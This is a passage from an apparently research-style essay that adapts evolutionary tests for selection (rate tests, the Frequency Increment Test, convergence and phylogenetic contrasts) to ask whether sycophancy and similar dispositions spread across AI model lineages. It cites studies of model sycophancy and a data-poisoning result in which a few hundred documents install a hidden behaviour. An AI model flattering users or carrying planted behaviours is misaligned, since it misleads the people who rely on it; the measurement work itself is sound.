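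An earlier analysis had found that a wing trait's rate of evolution was proportional to its mutational variance, but Jiang and Zhang showed that the method used would have given this result whether or not it was true. With a corrected method, a trait with ten times the mutational variance had diverged only about 3.5 times as much. The model also reproduced this pattern. Their explanation is that traits affected by many mutations also share mutations with more other traits. They concluded that neutrality was plausible but not proved.

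*A pleiotropic hitchhiking model recapitulates alignments between fly wing divergence and variation* gives a competing explanation. It argues that recent experiments have found little sign of the hidden costs that Jiang and Zhang's model requires. In its simulations, selection acts only on wing size and the veins change as a side effect, but the veins can still diverge more slowly than drift predicts.

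The same slow change can therefore result from selection on the trait, selection against side effects, or selection on a related trait. An AI tester could check the second possibility by measuring V_m twice, once in all sibling runs and once in only those that pass the developer's other release checks. Suppose the standard deviation in flattery is 2 points among all siblings but 1 point among those that pass, because runs that change flattery a lot also tend to get worse at programming. Over five generations, drift would produce a standard deviation of 4.5 points if calculated from all siblings, but only 2.2 points if calculated from those that pass. A 6-point shift would be 1.3 standard deviations by the first measure and 2.7 by the second, so using all siblings could hide selection for flattery.

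### Do the traits that matter most change fastest?

Another approach compares many traits in the same lineage. In the conference talk *Testing the neutral hypothesis of phenotypic evolution*, Zhang (2016) pointed out that studies of visible traits are biased towards ones that are likely to be adaptive. Wei-Chin Ho, Yoshikazu Ohya and Jianzhi Zhang published the full study under the same title in 2017. They examined 210 features of yeast cell shape, chosen because they were measurable, whether or not they seemed useful.

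Ho and colleagues extended the logic of dN/dS to traits. Broken genes change quickly because no mutation in them can do harm, while working genes change slowly. If selection only removes harmful changes, a trait should likewise change more slowly the more important it is, meaning the more a change in it affects fitness. Because mutations alter some traits more easily than others, they measured each trait's evolution relative to the typical size of a mutation's effect on it.

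Contrary to the neutral prediction, they found that the more important features of cell shape had evolved faster, both within and between species, which suggests that positive selection drove much of the change. When they applied the test to the activity levels of 3,466 genes, they could not reject neutrality.

A tester could apply the same idea to dispositions by dividing each one's change by its standard deviation between siblings. If flattery moved 12 points and its standard deviation is 2, it moved six standard deviations. If a preference between two names moved 15 points and its standard deviation is 5, it moved three. The tester would then check whether the dispositions that most affect people's choice of model had moved furthest on this measure. All the dispositions in a lineage have had the same number of generations, t, to change, so a mistake about t would not affect the ranking.

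If nobody measured a disposition at the time, the tester would have to estimate its importance later, perhaps by asking users to choose between sibling models that differ in it. A positive result would still be ambiguous, because developers probably change their training data most in the areas users care about. Important dispositions could therefore change fastest even if nobody selected among the resulting models.

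### How two dispositions change together

*Detecting natural selection in trait-trait coevolution* (Jiang and Zhang, 2023) tests whether selection has changed the relationship between traits. Some mutations affect two traits at once, so those traits tend to change together even under drift. If mutation produces one correlation between them but separate lineages show another, something other than mutation and drift probably shaped the correlation across lineages.

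The researchers measured the mutational correlation in 4,817 lines of yeast, each missing one gene, and the evolutionary correlation in 16 natural strains, after allowing for shared ancestry. They converted each correlation r with Fisher's formula, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], and calculated

Z = (z_E − z_M) / √[1/(n_E − 3) + 1/(n_M − 3)].

Here E stands for evolution and M for mutation, n_M is the number of mutant lines, and n_E is the number of natural strains minus one. A value of Z far from zero means the two correlations differ by more than sampling error would explain.

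The 220 traits form 24,090 pairs, and the correlations differed significantly in 6,743 of them. Because many pairs share a trait, false positives can come in large clusters, so Jiang and Zhang also simulated drift 1,000 times along the strains' family tree. A typical simulation produced about 300 significant pairs, and only 0.7% produced as many as the real data. In fruit flies, the correlations differed in 144 of 276 pairs of wing traits, and no simulation produced that many.

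In yeast, the evolutionary correlation was stronger than the mutational one in 2,727 pairs of traits, weaker in 1,221 and opposite in sign in 2,795. Further simulations suggest that selection for a particular ratio between two traits could have strengthened or reversed their correlation. Selection for a best value of each trait could have weakened it, whether that value was the same in every lineage or differed between lineages.

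The yeast evidence has weaknesses. Most of the 16 strains belong to one closely related group. The strains and the mutants also grew in different media, though a check suggested that this mattered little. Finally, the test assumes that mutation produces the same correlation in every strain.

For AI models, the tester would measure two dispositions in sibling runs and again across lineages. Some evidence suggests that dispositions are connected within individual models. In 9 of the 13 models in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), playing more agreeable characters was associated with more sycophancy. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that the internal pattern for sycophancy in small models overlaps most with the one for extraversion. Neither result gives the correlation between separately trained siblings, which the test requires.

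Suppose that flattery and risk-taking correlate at 0.6 across 30 siblings but at −0.3 across 13 lineages that separated from one parent. Z is then −2.6, and drift would produce a difference this large about 0.9% of the time. With only five lineages, the same correlations would give a Z of about −1, which drift could easily produce.

This comparison can reveal selection for a combination of dispositions even when neither disposition shows it alone. For example, flattery might rise by 6 points over five generations of a lineage while risk-taking falls by 6. If each disposition has a standard deviation of 2 points between siblings, the probability of a shift at least this large by chance is 18% for either one alone. But if the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.6, the probability of a combined shift at least this unusual is only 1.1%. Developers could have produced this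 shift by selecting for agreeable but cautious models.

However, selection can leave the correlation unchanged. If developers select for flattery and risk-taking rises as a side effect, the two may be correlated across lineages much as they are across siblings. The correlation test could then miss the selection, while a rate test might detect it in both dispositions.

### Biased data and changing recipes

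Biased variation can produce a false positive for selection in a rate test when the change came from training data. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) reports that further training on text from different fields shifted models' personality traits, and it looks for the causes in features of the text such as the frequency of commands. If new data raise flattery by 1.5 points per generation, they account for 7.5 points of a 12-point shift over five generations, and the remaining 4.5 points are only one standard deviation from zero.

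The tester can estimate this effect from unselected successors, but a small error in the estimate adds up over generations. If the scores of four successors have a standard deviation of 2 points, their average has a standard error of 1 point. Applying that one estimate to all five generations increases the error to 5 points, more than the 4.5 points expected from drift. The combined standard deviation is then 6.7 points, so an unexplained shift of 12 points would no longer be significant. If the tester estimates the effect separately in each generation, the errors partly cancel and the combined standard deviation falls to 5 points.

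A bias shared by every lineage adds the same amount to every score, so it does not change the spread between lineages or the correlation across them. For the same reason, these measures cannot detect selection that moves every lineage equally. Differences in training data between lineages are a greater problem. If some developers train on customer-service conversations that make models more flattering and more cautious, flattery and risk-taking could become negatively correlated across lineages without any selection. To correct for this, the tester would train unselected successors on each lineage's own data and subtract their average shift before calculating the correlation.

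Changes to the recipe can also alter the amount of random variation. If the standard deviations between siblings in five successive generations are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 1 points, the variances add up to 34 instead of 20, and the probability of a 12-point shift rises from 0.7% to about 4%. The correlation between two dispositions may also change with the recipe. The tester therefore needs siblings from every recipe in the lineage, and adds up the variances and covariances across generations to calculate the shifts and correlations expected by chance.

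## What can a series of releases show?

A rate test needs sibling runs to show how much a trait changes by chance. Outsiders can rarely train sibling runs, but they may have access to a series of past releases. The changes between releases vary in size and direction, and this variation gives a rough measure of how large chance changes are. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013) introduced the Frequency Increment Test in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*. The test checks whether a variant's frequency changes in one direction more consistently than expected from drift alone.

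### Two series with the same rise

Suppose a large family of models goes through six rounds of releases, and v is the share of models in each round that usually flatter users. Under drift, the average change in v is zero. The variance of the change is proportional to v(1 − v) and to the time that has passed, so a share near 50% moves more than one near 0% or 100%. The test puts all the changes on the same scale:

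Y = (new share − old share) / √(2v(1 − v) × elapsed time),

where v is the old share. If only drift is at work, the values of Y follow a bell curve centred on zero. The width of the curve depends on the population size, which the tester usually doesn't know, so the tester estimates it from the values themselves. With L changes whose standard deviation is S, the test statistic is

t = (average of Y) / (S/√L).

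Here are two hypothetical series, with one round as the unit of time.

| | Steady series | Uneven series |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.20, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.34, 0.28, 0.45, 0.36, 0.50 |
| Values of Y | 0.106, 0.081, 0.107, 0.058, 0.115 | 0.247, −0.090, 0.268, −0.128, 0.206 |
| Average of Y | 0.093 | 0.101 |
| Standard deviation | 0.023 | 0.193 |
| t | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Probability under drift | 0.09% | 31% |

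Both shares rise from 20% to 50%, but the test rejects drift only for the steady series. The uneven series has a slightly larger average change, but its standard deviation is eight times larger. If chance can move the share by 17 points in one round, it can easily add 30 points over five rounds.

The test needs at least three rounds, because two rounds give only one change, which isn't enough to estimate how much the changes vary. To be significant at the 5% level, t must exceed 12.7 with three rounds and 2.8 with six.

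Short series can reveal only strong selection. Feder and colleagues estimate that the test works best when selection has almost carried a variant to fixation by the end of the series. To get that close in five generations from a 50% share, flattering models would have to leave about 1.8 times as many descendants per generation as the others. With a 1% advantage, their share would grow from 20% to only 20.8% in that time. The test can also miss extremely strong selection, because a variant that takes over between two rounds leaves only one change to analyse.

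### Training data can produce the steady series

Suppose every model leaves the same number of descendants, but in each round new training text causes 9% of the models that would not otherwise flatter users to do so. The share of models that flatter users rises from 20% to 27%, 34%, 40%, 45% and 50%. For this series t is also 8.9, even though nobody preferred one model to another.

A significant result therefore shows that the change had a consistent direction. It is evidence of selection only if new variants don't tend to differ from their parents in a particular direction, and the directed changes on Hugging Face suggest that AI models often do. A tester who knows each model's parent can correct for this by subtracting the average difference between parent and child in each round, which is the second term of the Price equation, and then testing the remaining change, which would be zero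 in this example.

Even after this correction, flattery may have spread only because it came with something else that people preferred. Feder and colleagues point out that the test detects selection on a variant or on anything completely linked to it.

The test also assumes a constant population size. *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies* (Nishino, 2013) proposes a version that uses independent reference variants to allow for changes in size. For AI models, trivial preferences could serve as the reference. If the shares of these preferences also began to vary more widely, the tester would know that drift had become stronger.

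### A share of models or one model's answers

Someone who follows a single line of releases can track the probability that the current model gives a flattering answer. Like a share of models, this probability runs from 0 to 1, but it drifts because of accidents in training, whereas a share drifts because some models by chance leave more descendants than others. The variance from training accidents need not be proportional to v(1 − v).

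The test does fit a single lineage if each model learns the behaviour from a limited sample of its parent's answers, because this is Wright–Fisher resampling. *Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) describes such a chain of learners, which Florencia Reali and Thomas Griffiths studied. Each learner hears a sample of the previous one's speech and estimates how often to use each variant. The learner's prior assumptions have the same effect as mutation. For example, a learner who starts by considering every frequency equally likely and hears one variant 4 times out of 20 will estimate its frequency at 5/22, or 23%. Over generations, this pulls the frequency towards 50% without any selection.

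For ordinary fine-tuning, a tester is safer using scores and the variance between sibling runs. Rescaling makes little difference for mid-range probabilities. Without it, t for the steady series would be 8.5 instead of 8.9. It matters a great deal for rare behaviours, because after rescaling a change of one percentage point counts five times as much at 1% as at 50%.

Whether chance changes accumulate matters even more. They don't if a developer retrains each model from scratch, so an unusually flattering release will usually be followed by a less flattering one, and the series will zigzag. The Frequency Increment Test treats the zigzags as a sign of strong drift. But when releases are independent, the appropriate null hypothesis is random scatter around a constant average. Under that hypothesis, a straight line fitted to the six points of the uneven series has a significant upward slope (p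 = 0.034). The same six numbers are therefore consistent with drift in a line of fine-tunes but suggest a trend in a line of models retrained from scratch.

Measurement error causes similar zigzags. In Feder and colleagues' simulations, the test's probabilities were accurate when each frequency was estimated from a sample of 500. With samples of 100 or fewer, the test rejected drift too rarely and missed more real selection.

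### English verbs with two past tenses

Language researchers have used the test on much longer series. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, applied it to 36 English verbs with two past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They rejected drift for six verbs. Four of these ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") were moving towards the irregular form, although the prevailing theory predicts that verbs become more regular.

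*Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (Newberry, Ahern and colleagues, 2017), the published version, reports the same six verbs. It adds a false-discovery rate of 30%, because 36 tests at the 5% level would produce about two positive results by chance. But drift alone would be unlikely to produce the distribution of p-values across all 36 verbs, so selection probably acted on some of them.

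Among the 20 verbs most consistent with drift, the rarer ones had drifted more. If the same holds for AI models, behaviours that are rare in training data should drift more than common ones. Newberry and colleagues also caution that drift can mask selection. They think speakers probably favour "knit" over "knitted", but too weakly for the test to detect.

The test does not identify the cause of selection. Newberry and colleagues propose that rhyme explains some of the irregular forms. For example, "dove" became more common after the invention of cars made people write "drove" more often. In all 11 cases where similar-sounding irregular verbs were becoming more common, the estimated selection favoured the irregular form. A change in how often people use one word can therefore favour a particular form of another word, even if their meanings are unrelated.

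They also studied how "You say not" became "You do not say". They rejected drift for negative statements and commands but not for questions. They suggest that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then favoured it elsewhere for consistency. They had reached the same conclusions in the 2016 version, although the probability for negative questions fell from 77% to 27% between the two versions.

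Newberry and colleagues count any bias in copying as selection, but Blythe explains that linguists disagree about this. Some think a form that is easier to pronounce has a selective advantage. William Croft instead argues that ease of pronunciation affects which new variants arise, and that social factors, such as the prestige of the people who use a form, determine which variants spread. The same distinction between biased variation and selection applies to AI models, and a steady rise in frequency is compatible with both.

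### How the choice of time points changes the verdict

Texts do not come in generations, so researchers have to group years into bins. Newberry and colleagues used bins with roughly equal numbers of words. For "light", the first bin covered 1810 to 1863 and the last covered 1994 to 2009.

*Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with 13 ways of binning the data. Most binnings showed selection in three to seven verbs, which supports the general conclusion, but the verbs were not always the same. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" showed selection under most binnings, and "sneak" never did when all the bins covered the same number of years. The wide first bin had hidden a sharp change in "burn", whose regular form rose from 36% to 82% over the first three decades.

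The test is also less reliable when frequencies are near 0% or 100%. The form "telled" occurred only four times in the last nine of the 12 bins, yet the test gave "tell" a fairly low probability of 12% under drift. Newberry and colleagues had added one occurrence to each bin that had none, because the test cannot handle a frequency of exactly zero. Small changes in how often people wrote "told" then looked like changes in the share of "telled". A tester would face the same problem with a disposition that appears in one answer in a thousand.

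Karjus and colleagues also simulated series with known strengths of selection. Binning made the test reject drift too often when there was no selection and too rarely when selection was strong. With 200 generations grouped into ten bins, the test missed selection in over 10% of cases with a 7% advantage and over 90% of cases with a 10% advantage. It also failed to detect selection when speakers first favoured a variant and later avoided it, although it did detect selection in each half of the series when the halves were tested separately.

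Releases of AI models provide natural time points, but a tester still has to decide which releases to count. Suppose the tester counts only the first, third and fifth rounds of the uneven series, treating the others as minor updates. The shares are then 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, which give a t of 17 and a probability of 3.7%, so the tester rejects drift. The second, fourth and sixth rounds give a probability of 24%. The tester should therefore choose the releases before seeing the results, and report how the results would change with other choices.

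### A more reliable method

The Frequency Increment Test relies on a bell curve, which allows impossible shares below 0% or above 100%. In *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) use a distribution that stays within those limits and gives separate probabilities to a variant's extinction and its fixation. They find the population size and selection coefficient that best fit the whole series. They measure how much better this model fits than one without selection, and compare that improvement with the improvements in 1,000 series simulated without selection.

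They applied both methods to the 36 verbs, using bins of 10, 20 and 40 years. Of the 108 results from the Frequency Increment Test, 30 were unreliable because the changes did not follow a bell curve, which that test assumes and the new method does not.

Under the new method, ten verbs showed fairly consistent signs of selection, four towards the irregular form and six towards the regular one. Only "light", "wake" and "smell" were also among the six verbs for which Newberry and colleagues had found signs of selection. The ten included "burn" and "spill", which they had given as examples of changes that drift could explain.

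The results still varied with bin width, which Guerrero Montero and colleagues attribute to the data rather than the method. The results were broadly similar to those in *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks* (2020), which used a neural network trained on simulated series to recognise selection. However, both methods assume Wright–Fisher resampling, so their agreement does not show that speakers choose words this way.

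Guerrero Montero and colleagues acknowledge that their selection coefficient combines every cause of systematic change. To investigate one cause, they compared 19 verbs ending in "d" or "t", whose regular past tense repeats a similar sound ("betted"), with 34 other verbs. Nine of the 19 were becoming irregular, compared with seven of the 34, a difference that had a 3.1% probability of arising by chance. A tester could similarly compare dispositions that users notice and like with dispositions that users rarely notice. If training data affect both groups equally but the first group spreads faster, that would suggest selection by users.

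The method can also estimate when selection changed. For five groups of Spanish words affected by spelling reforms, the estimated change fell within 12 years of each reform. In two groups, the old spelling was already disappearing before the reform, so the official rule probably followed a change in usage. With a long enough series of releases, a tester could use the method to check whether a rise in flattery began before or after a developer started rewarding models for users' ratings.

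### Why rare variants matter

Different processes can produce the same frequencies. If thousands of parents choose baby names for different reasons, the combined result may look like random copying. In *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017) therefore counted how many names parents had used once, twice and so on, instead of following individual names over time. Their data covered every first name registered in South Australia from 1944 to 2013.

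If parents copied names at random and occasionally invented new ones, about half of all names would appear only once. There would be about an eighth as many names that appeared 40 times as names that appeared ten times. The real data had more names that never caught on and more extremely popular ones, but fewer in between. A bias against new names, which fades once other parents start to use them, fitted the data much better.

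O'Dwyer and Kandler then removed the rare names, as many published datasets do for privacy. This changed the conclusion completely.

| Names included | Process that the data suggest |
|---|---|
| All names | Bias against new names |
| Names given at least five times over the 70 years | Random copying |
| In each year, names given at least five times that year | Bias in favour of new names |

With the full data, they could rule out random copying and a preference for novelty, which they could not have done with the popular names alone. They don't conclude that parents dislike new names, because other processes might fit the full data equally well. For instance, most new names might have some particular disadvantage.

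In a family of AI models, the rare variants are models that hardly anyone copied. Lists of the most downloaded models and histories of a company's official releases both leave them out. People built on only two of the direct descendants of IBM's granite model, and a tester who left out the others could not check whether they differed from those two. Public repositories contain many unsuccessful models, but not the candidates that developers discarded before release.

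### Trends in fossils and in short release histories

For a disposition measured as a score, the closest counterpart to the Frequency Increment Test comes from palaeontology. In *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (2006), Gene Hunt describes the history of a fossil trait as a series of steps with a certain mean and variance. The mean step is zero in a random walk and nonzero in a trend. In a third model, stasis, the trait fluctuates around a fixed value. The researcher calculates how probable the observed series is under each model and penalises models with more parameters, because they can fit a wider range of data.

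AICc, a common score for comparing models, penalises extra parameters more heavily when there are few data, and in a short series the penalty is severe. Suppose six releases score 50, 54, 56, 61, 62 and 67 for flattery. A t-test on the five steps gives a t of 4.2 and a p-value of 0.014. With six releases, a trend has a better AICc than a random walk only if t exceeds 3.3. Here it does, but the odds in favour of the trend are only about 2.4 to 1. With five releases, t would have to exceed 7.6, and with four, AICc cannot be calculated for a trend.

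A weak trend can also look like noise. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), a paper on human evolution, explains that when the mean step is small compared with the variation between steps, a trait often reverses in the short term but still shows a long-term trend. If the mean step is half the standard deviation of the steps, the trait will fall in 31% of generations but has a 2% chance of being lower after 16 generations than at the start. Five steps would usually be too few to reveal such a trend.

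*A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) reports another problem, found in both simulations and real fossil series. With realistic measurement errors, the variance of the steps is extremely difficult to estimate. The estimate is often negative, so researchers have to set it to zero, which leaves a model with no drift. They may then overestimate or underestimate the trend.

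AI testers with access to the models can avoid much of this difficulty. They can reduce measurement error by asking more questions, and developers can estimate the variance of the steps from sibling runs. If drift over five generations has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, as in the earlier rate test, the rise of 17 points is 3.8 standard deviations, which is much stronger evidence against chance than the six scores alone.

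According to *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017), sustained trends are the least common pattern in the fossil record, and most traits change at rates closer to stasis than to a random walk. In AI models, stasis would be weak evidence of stabilising selection, because retraining from scratch with the same recipe also produces it.

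## Does the same disposition in separate lineages show selection?

One series of releases is often too short to reveal a trend, but several lineages can act as repetitions of the same experiment. If six companies' models all become more flattering, something may be favouring flattery. Biologists reason this way about convergence, in which lineages evolve the same trait separately rather than inheriting it from each other or from a common ancestor. Dolphins, unlike sharks, descend from land mammals, but both have streamlined bodies, which biologists attribute to selection for fast swimming.

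When separate lineages share a disposition, selection is the best remaining explanation if the lineages changed independently, their common ancestor lacked the disposition, chance rarely produces it, and new variants are not biased towards it before selection. Any of these premises can fail in AI models.

### Six lineages out of six

The sign test counts how many lineages moved in each direction and ignores how far they moved. Under drift, each lineage is equally likely to become more or less flattering. The probability that six independent lineages all move the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, where the factor of two allows for either direction. That is just below the usual 5% threshold. The probability of a split at least as uneven as five to one is 0.22.

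If four of the six companies buy training text from the same supplier, and that text makes models more flattering, their four lineages count as one observation, leaving three independent observations in total. Drift alone would move all three in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25, so almost no evidence of selection remains even though all six scores rose.

Lineages may also be partly dependent on one another. The table gives the probability that every lineage changes in the same direction without selection, assuming the changes are normally distributed and equally correlated between every pair of lineages.

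| Correlation between lineages' changes | Six of six agree | Twenty of twenty agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 10% |

Even a weak correlation between lineages makes the test unreliable when there are only six, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is unremarkable for all of even twenty lineages to move the same way. If six lineages are independent, a tester who checks 100 unrelated dispositions should still expect about three dispositions to move the same way in all six by chance.

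### Inherited traits and common accidents

Six fine-tunes of one model may all flatter users because that model did. Checking this requires knowing which model was the parent, and public records are sometimes unreliable. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, compared models' weights with the parents listed for them on Hugging Face. Of 101 labels, two named a parent that appeared unrelated to the model. Ritch also found eight training runs whose listed parent was a finished Qwen chatbot but whose weights were far closer to the base model that chatbot was built from. Ritch does not call these labels wrong, but a tester who relied on them might find flattery in the chatbot and wrongly conclude that the eight runs had inherited it.

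Even if the ancestor lacked the trait, the trait may be a common accident of training. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, under some settings one run in three produced a model that deferred to wrong suggestions. If a trait arises in a third of runs and six companies each train one model, there is a 32% chance that at least three models will have it, even if no company prefers it.

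The form of the question can also create convergence. If a probe allows only "yes" or "no" and the ancestor usually answered "yes", any two lineages that changed must now agree. With ten equally likely alternatives, two changed lineages would agree only 10% of the time.

### The background rate of convergence in biology

The same problem arises with proteins, because most positions in a protein can accept only a few of the 20 amino acids. In 2015, Zhengting Zou and Jianzhi Zhang tested whether the proteins of 12 fruit fly species and 17 mammals had converged more often than neutral evolution predicts. The prediction depended heavily on which amino acids they assumed each position could accept. Once they allowed for differences between positions, neutral models could explain the amount of convergence they observed.

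In another study that year, Zou and Zhang re-examined a claim that selection had caused widespread convergence between the proteins of bats and toothed whales, which evolved echolocation separately. They compared echolocating lineages with similar lineages that do not echolocate and found that convergence was generally no stronger among the echolocators, so most of the reported convergence was ordinary background convergence.

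The same comparison would work for AI. Suppose three companies choose releases largely by user ratings and three others ignore ratings. If flattery has risen equally in both groups, the rise is probably background convergence. If it has risen only in the first group, selection by users becomes more plausible, provided the groups' training data do not differ in the same way.

A tester could also check trivial preferences. If the six lineages have also converged on preferring tails to heads, which hardly anyone would select for, they probably share a source of text.

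### Correcting for shared ancestry

Companies in such a comparison may have built on the same base models. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that related species are not independent observations and proposed a correction called independent contrasts. A researcher compares the differences between relatives instead of the species' values, because each difference arose after the two separated.

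In this hypothetical example, developers made two models from base A and two from base B. The third column shows how much weight each developer gave user ratings when choosing a release.

| Model | Base | Weight on user ratings | Flattery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 30% | 60 |
| A2 | A | 28% | 64 |
| B1 | B | 10% | 40 |
| B2 | B | 12% | 44 |

Treating the four models as independent gives a correlation of 0.97 between ratings and flattery (p = 0.025). Felsenstein's method replaces the four models with three contrasts. The difference between A1 and A2 is +2 for ratings and −4 for flattery. Between B1 and B2, it is −2 for ratings and −4 for flattery. Between the averages of the two families, it is +18 for ratings and +20 for flattery.

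Lineages that have been apart for longer should differ more, so the method divides each contrast by the square root of the total branch length separating the two sides. If every branch is one generation long, the divisor is √2 for the siblings. For the two families it is √3, because the method adds half a generation to each side to allow for the error in estimating a base model from its two descendants. The correlation between the contrasts is 0.93, and the p-value rises to 0.07.

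Nearly all the support now comes from the contrast between the families, while the two sibling contrasts point in opposite directions. Base A may simply have had more flattering training text than base B. Models from more bases would help more than further fine-tunes of these two, which would help only if their developers differed in how much they relied on ratings.

### Family trees from outputs and weights

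Felsenstein's method needs a family tree. Where developers have not published one, researchers can try to infer it from what the models write. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, treat a prompt as a gene and the first few characters of the continuation as a variant of that gene. They give each model 128 unfinished lines of mathematics or code, 32 times each. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that two models give a certain continuation, the similarity between the models is

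S = ΣP₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²),

where each sum covers every continuation of every prompt. The distance is −ln S, a measure that geneticists use for populations. With a single prompt and two possible continuations, a model that chooses one of them 70% of the time is at a distance of 0.02 from a model that does so 60% of the time, and 0.71 from one that does so 10% of the time. A standard algorithm then joins the closest models into a tree.

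Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. The inferred tree had the correct branching order for five Mistral models whose history they knew. However, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that these trees have no root and place every model at the tip of a branch, even if it is the parent of another. Without a root, someone testing for convergence cannot tell which model was the ancestor or whether it lacked the trait.

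Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, use whole answers instead of opening characters. They took 600 questions from six benchmarks and converted the answers of 305 models, from 153 organisations, into numbers that represent their meaning. A random projection then compressed each model's numbers into a short list, the model's "DNA". In the best version, a classifier given the DNA of two models could tell related pairs from unrelated ones with a score of about 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

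Ritch's method, Spanner, compares weights. It describes each layer of a network by the relations it creates between words and word fragments shared by all the models, then measures the angle between two models' sets of layers. The angle is zero for identical models and about 1.571 for unrelated ones. Spanner ignores silent changes, such as reordering a network's units. Ritch tested Spanner and PhyloLM on 117 models with documented histories, most of them from the Qwen family.

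| Test | Spanner (weights) | PhyloLM (outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent–child pairs detected, with 1% false alarms | 99% | 66% |
| Families placed on a branch of their own | 35 of 49 | 20 of 49 |

The gap was smaller on the models Yax and colleagues used, where the two methods were about equally good at telling siblings from cousins within a lineage. Most of the models Ritch tested were small by commercial standards.

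Spanner might also supply the branch lengths for Felsenstein's method. As one small model trained, the square of the angle rose almost exactly in proportion to the total size of the training steps, so it could serve as a clock, much as mutations do in genetics. This no longer works once the angle nears its maximum. Long further training can take a model most of the way to that maximum, so Spanner can miss a real parent. It failed to connect a one-billion-parameter Llama model with its parent, a larger Llama that Meta had cut down and then retrained.

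Trees built from model outputs can hide convergence. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, models that behave alike have similar DNA, whether they inherited the behaviour or acquired it separately. If selection made two unrelated lineages behave alike, the tree might place them together, and correcting for ancestry would then remove the evidence of selection. Building the tree from responses to mathematics prompts and measuring flattery with other prompts reduces this risk.

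The result also depends on how outputs are compared. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied PhyloLM and another output-based measure to 30 models, and the two measures ranked pairs of models differently.

### Text that separate lineages share

Two models can look independent by their weights even when their training was almost the same. Ritch compared two runs of a small model called Pythia that began with identical weights. One run used a standard collection of text, and the other used the same collection without duplicates. The angle between their weights was 0.38 after 512 training steps and 1.55 at the end, close to the value for unrelated models. If the text had made both models flattering, a tree based on weights would have shown two independent cases of flattery.

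PhyloLM may detect some inheritance that comparisons of weights miss. Among models with no known connection through their weights, it gave a median distance of 0.78 for pairs from the same laboratory and 1.16 for pairs from different laboratories. Spanner gave both groups the same angle. Ritch treats models from one laboratory as independent, which is right for their weights. But a laboratory probably reuses data and recipes, and a model that inherits either belongs to the same lineage. The greater similarity between the outputs of models from the same laboratory may therefore reflect inheritance.

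Different laboratories also train their models on much of the same public web. Gilestro cites experiments in which about 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest saw about twenty times as much text as the smallest. If several companies collected the same few hundred web pages, those pages could in principle give all their models the same habit. Comparing the models' weights or the companies' overall mix of data would not reveal the connection.

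### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which may belong to a competitor. American officials and AI companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing products.

If one company has distilled another's model, a tester cannot treat their lineages as independent. Even a small amount of text from the other company's model may be enough to transmit a disposition.

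Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation between unrelated models, because the student never receives the teacher's weights. In the four cases where Ritch could compare them, student and teacher looked unrelated. Ritch recommends adding a method based on outputs, but PhyloLM's results for distillation were not encouraging either. Across seven cases, the median distance from the teacher was 0.99 for the students and 0.80 for the students' base models. The uncertainty is large, but the results show no sign that distillation moved the students closer to their teachers on these prompts. A tester might do better by probing for the teacher's known oddities, or by checking whether a disposition appeared in the student only after it appeared in the teacher.

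Selection can also act through distillation. If five companies distil a flattering model because users like it, their choice spreads its dispositions to five new models. The sign test would wrongly count these as five separate origins of flattery, when flattery arose once and was then copied. The tester should instead ask whether companies copied flattering models more often than others.

This kind of copying, like merging, also lets branches in the history of AI models rejoin, so that history is not really a tree. Ritch compares this to hybridisation and to the transfer of genes between species. An algorithm that allows branches to rejoin recovered 40 of the 49 families from Ritch's distances, while the standard algorithm recovered 35. Felsenstein's contrasts assume that lineages never rejoin, so a tester would have to leave out merged and distilled models or use a method designed for networks.

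### The same feedback in every laboratory

Companies that share no text can also produce the same disposition by training in similar ways. If people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, six companies that reward highly rated answers may all end up with flattering models. A tester who studies releases would classify this as biased variation.

The tester can separate the effect of training from selection among models by training unselected successors in each lineage with that lineage's own data and feedback. The tester then subtracts the change in those successors from the lineage's observed change and applies the sign test to the differences. The following changes in flattery scores are hypothetical.

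| Lineage | Change in the release | Average change in unselected successors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +6 | −1 |
| 2 | +7 | +5 | +2 |
| 3 | +4 | +5 | −1 |
| 4 | +9 | +8 | +1 |
| 5 | +6 | +7 | −1 |
| 6 | +8 | +6 | +2 |

All six releases became more flattering, but only three did so by more than their unselected successors. These results therefore no longer support selection among models, though they are still strong evidence that this kind of training produces flattery. A developer who wants less flattery would do better to change the feedback, since choosing different candidates would have little effect.

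### Designs that engineers invented repeatedly

The most direct claim of convergence in AI concerns network design. Spiro also listed 14 features that were each invented three to five times by different research groups. They include attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily, and gating, which controls how much information passes through. Under a stricter rule that required different fields of application and no shared authors, the counts for attention and gating each fell from five to four.

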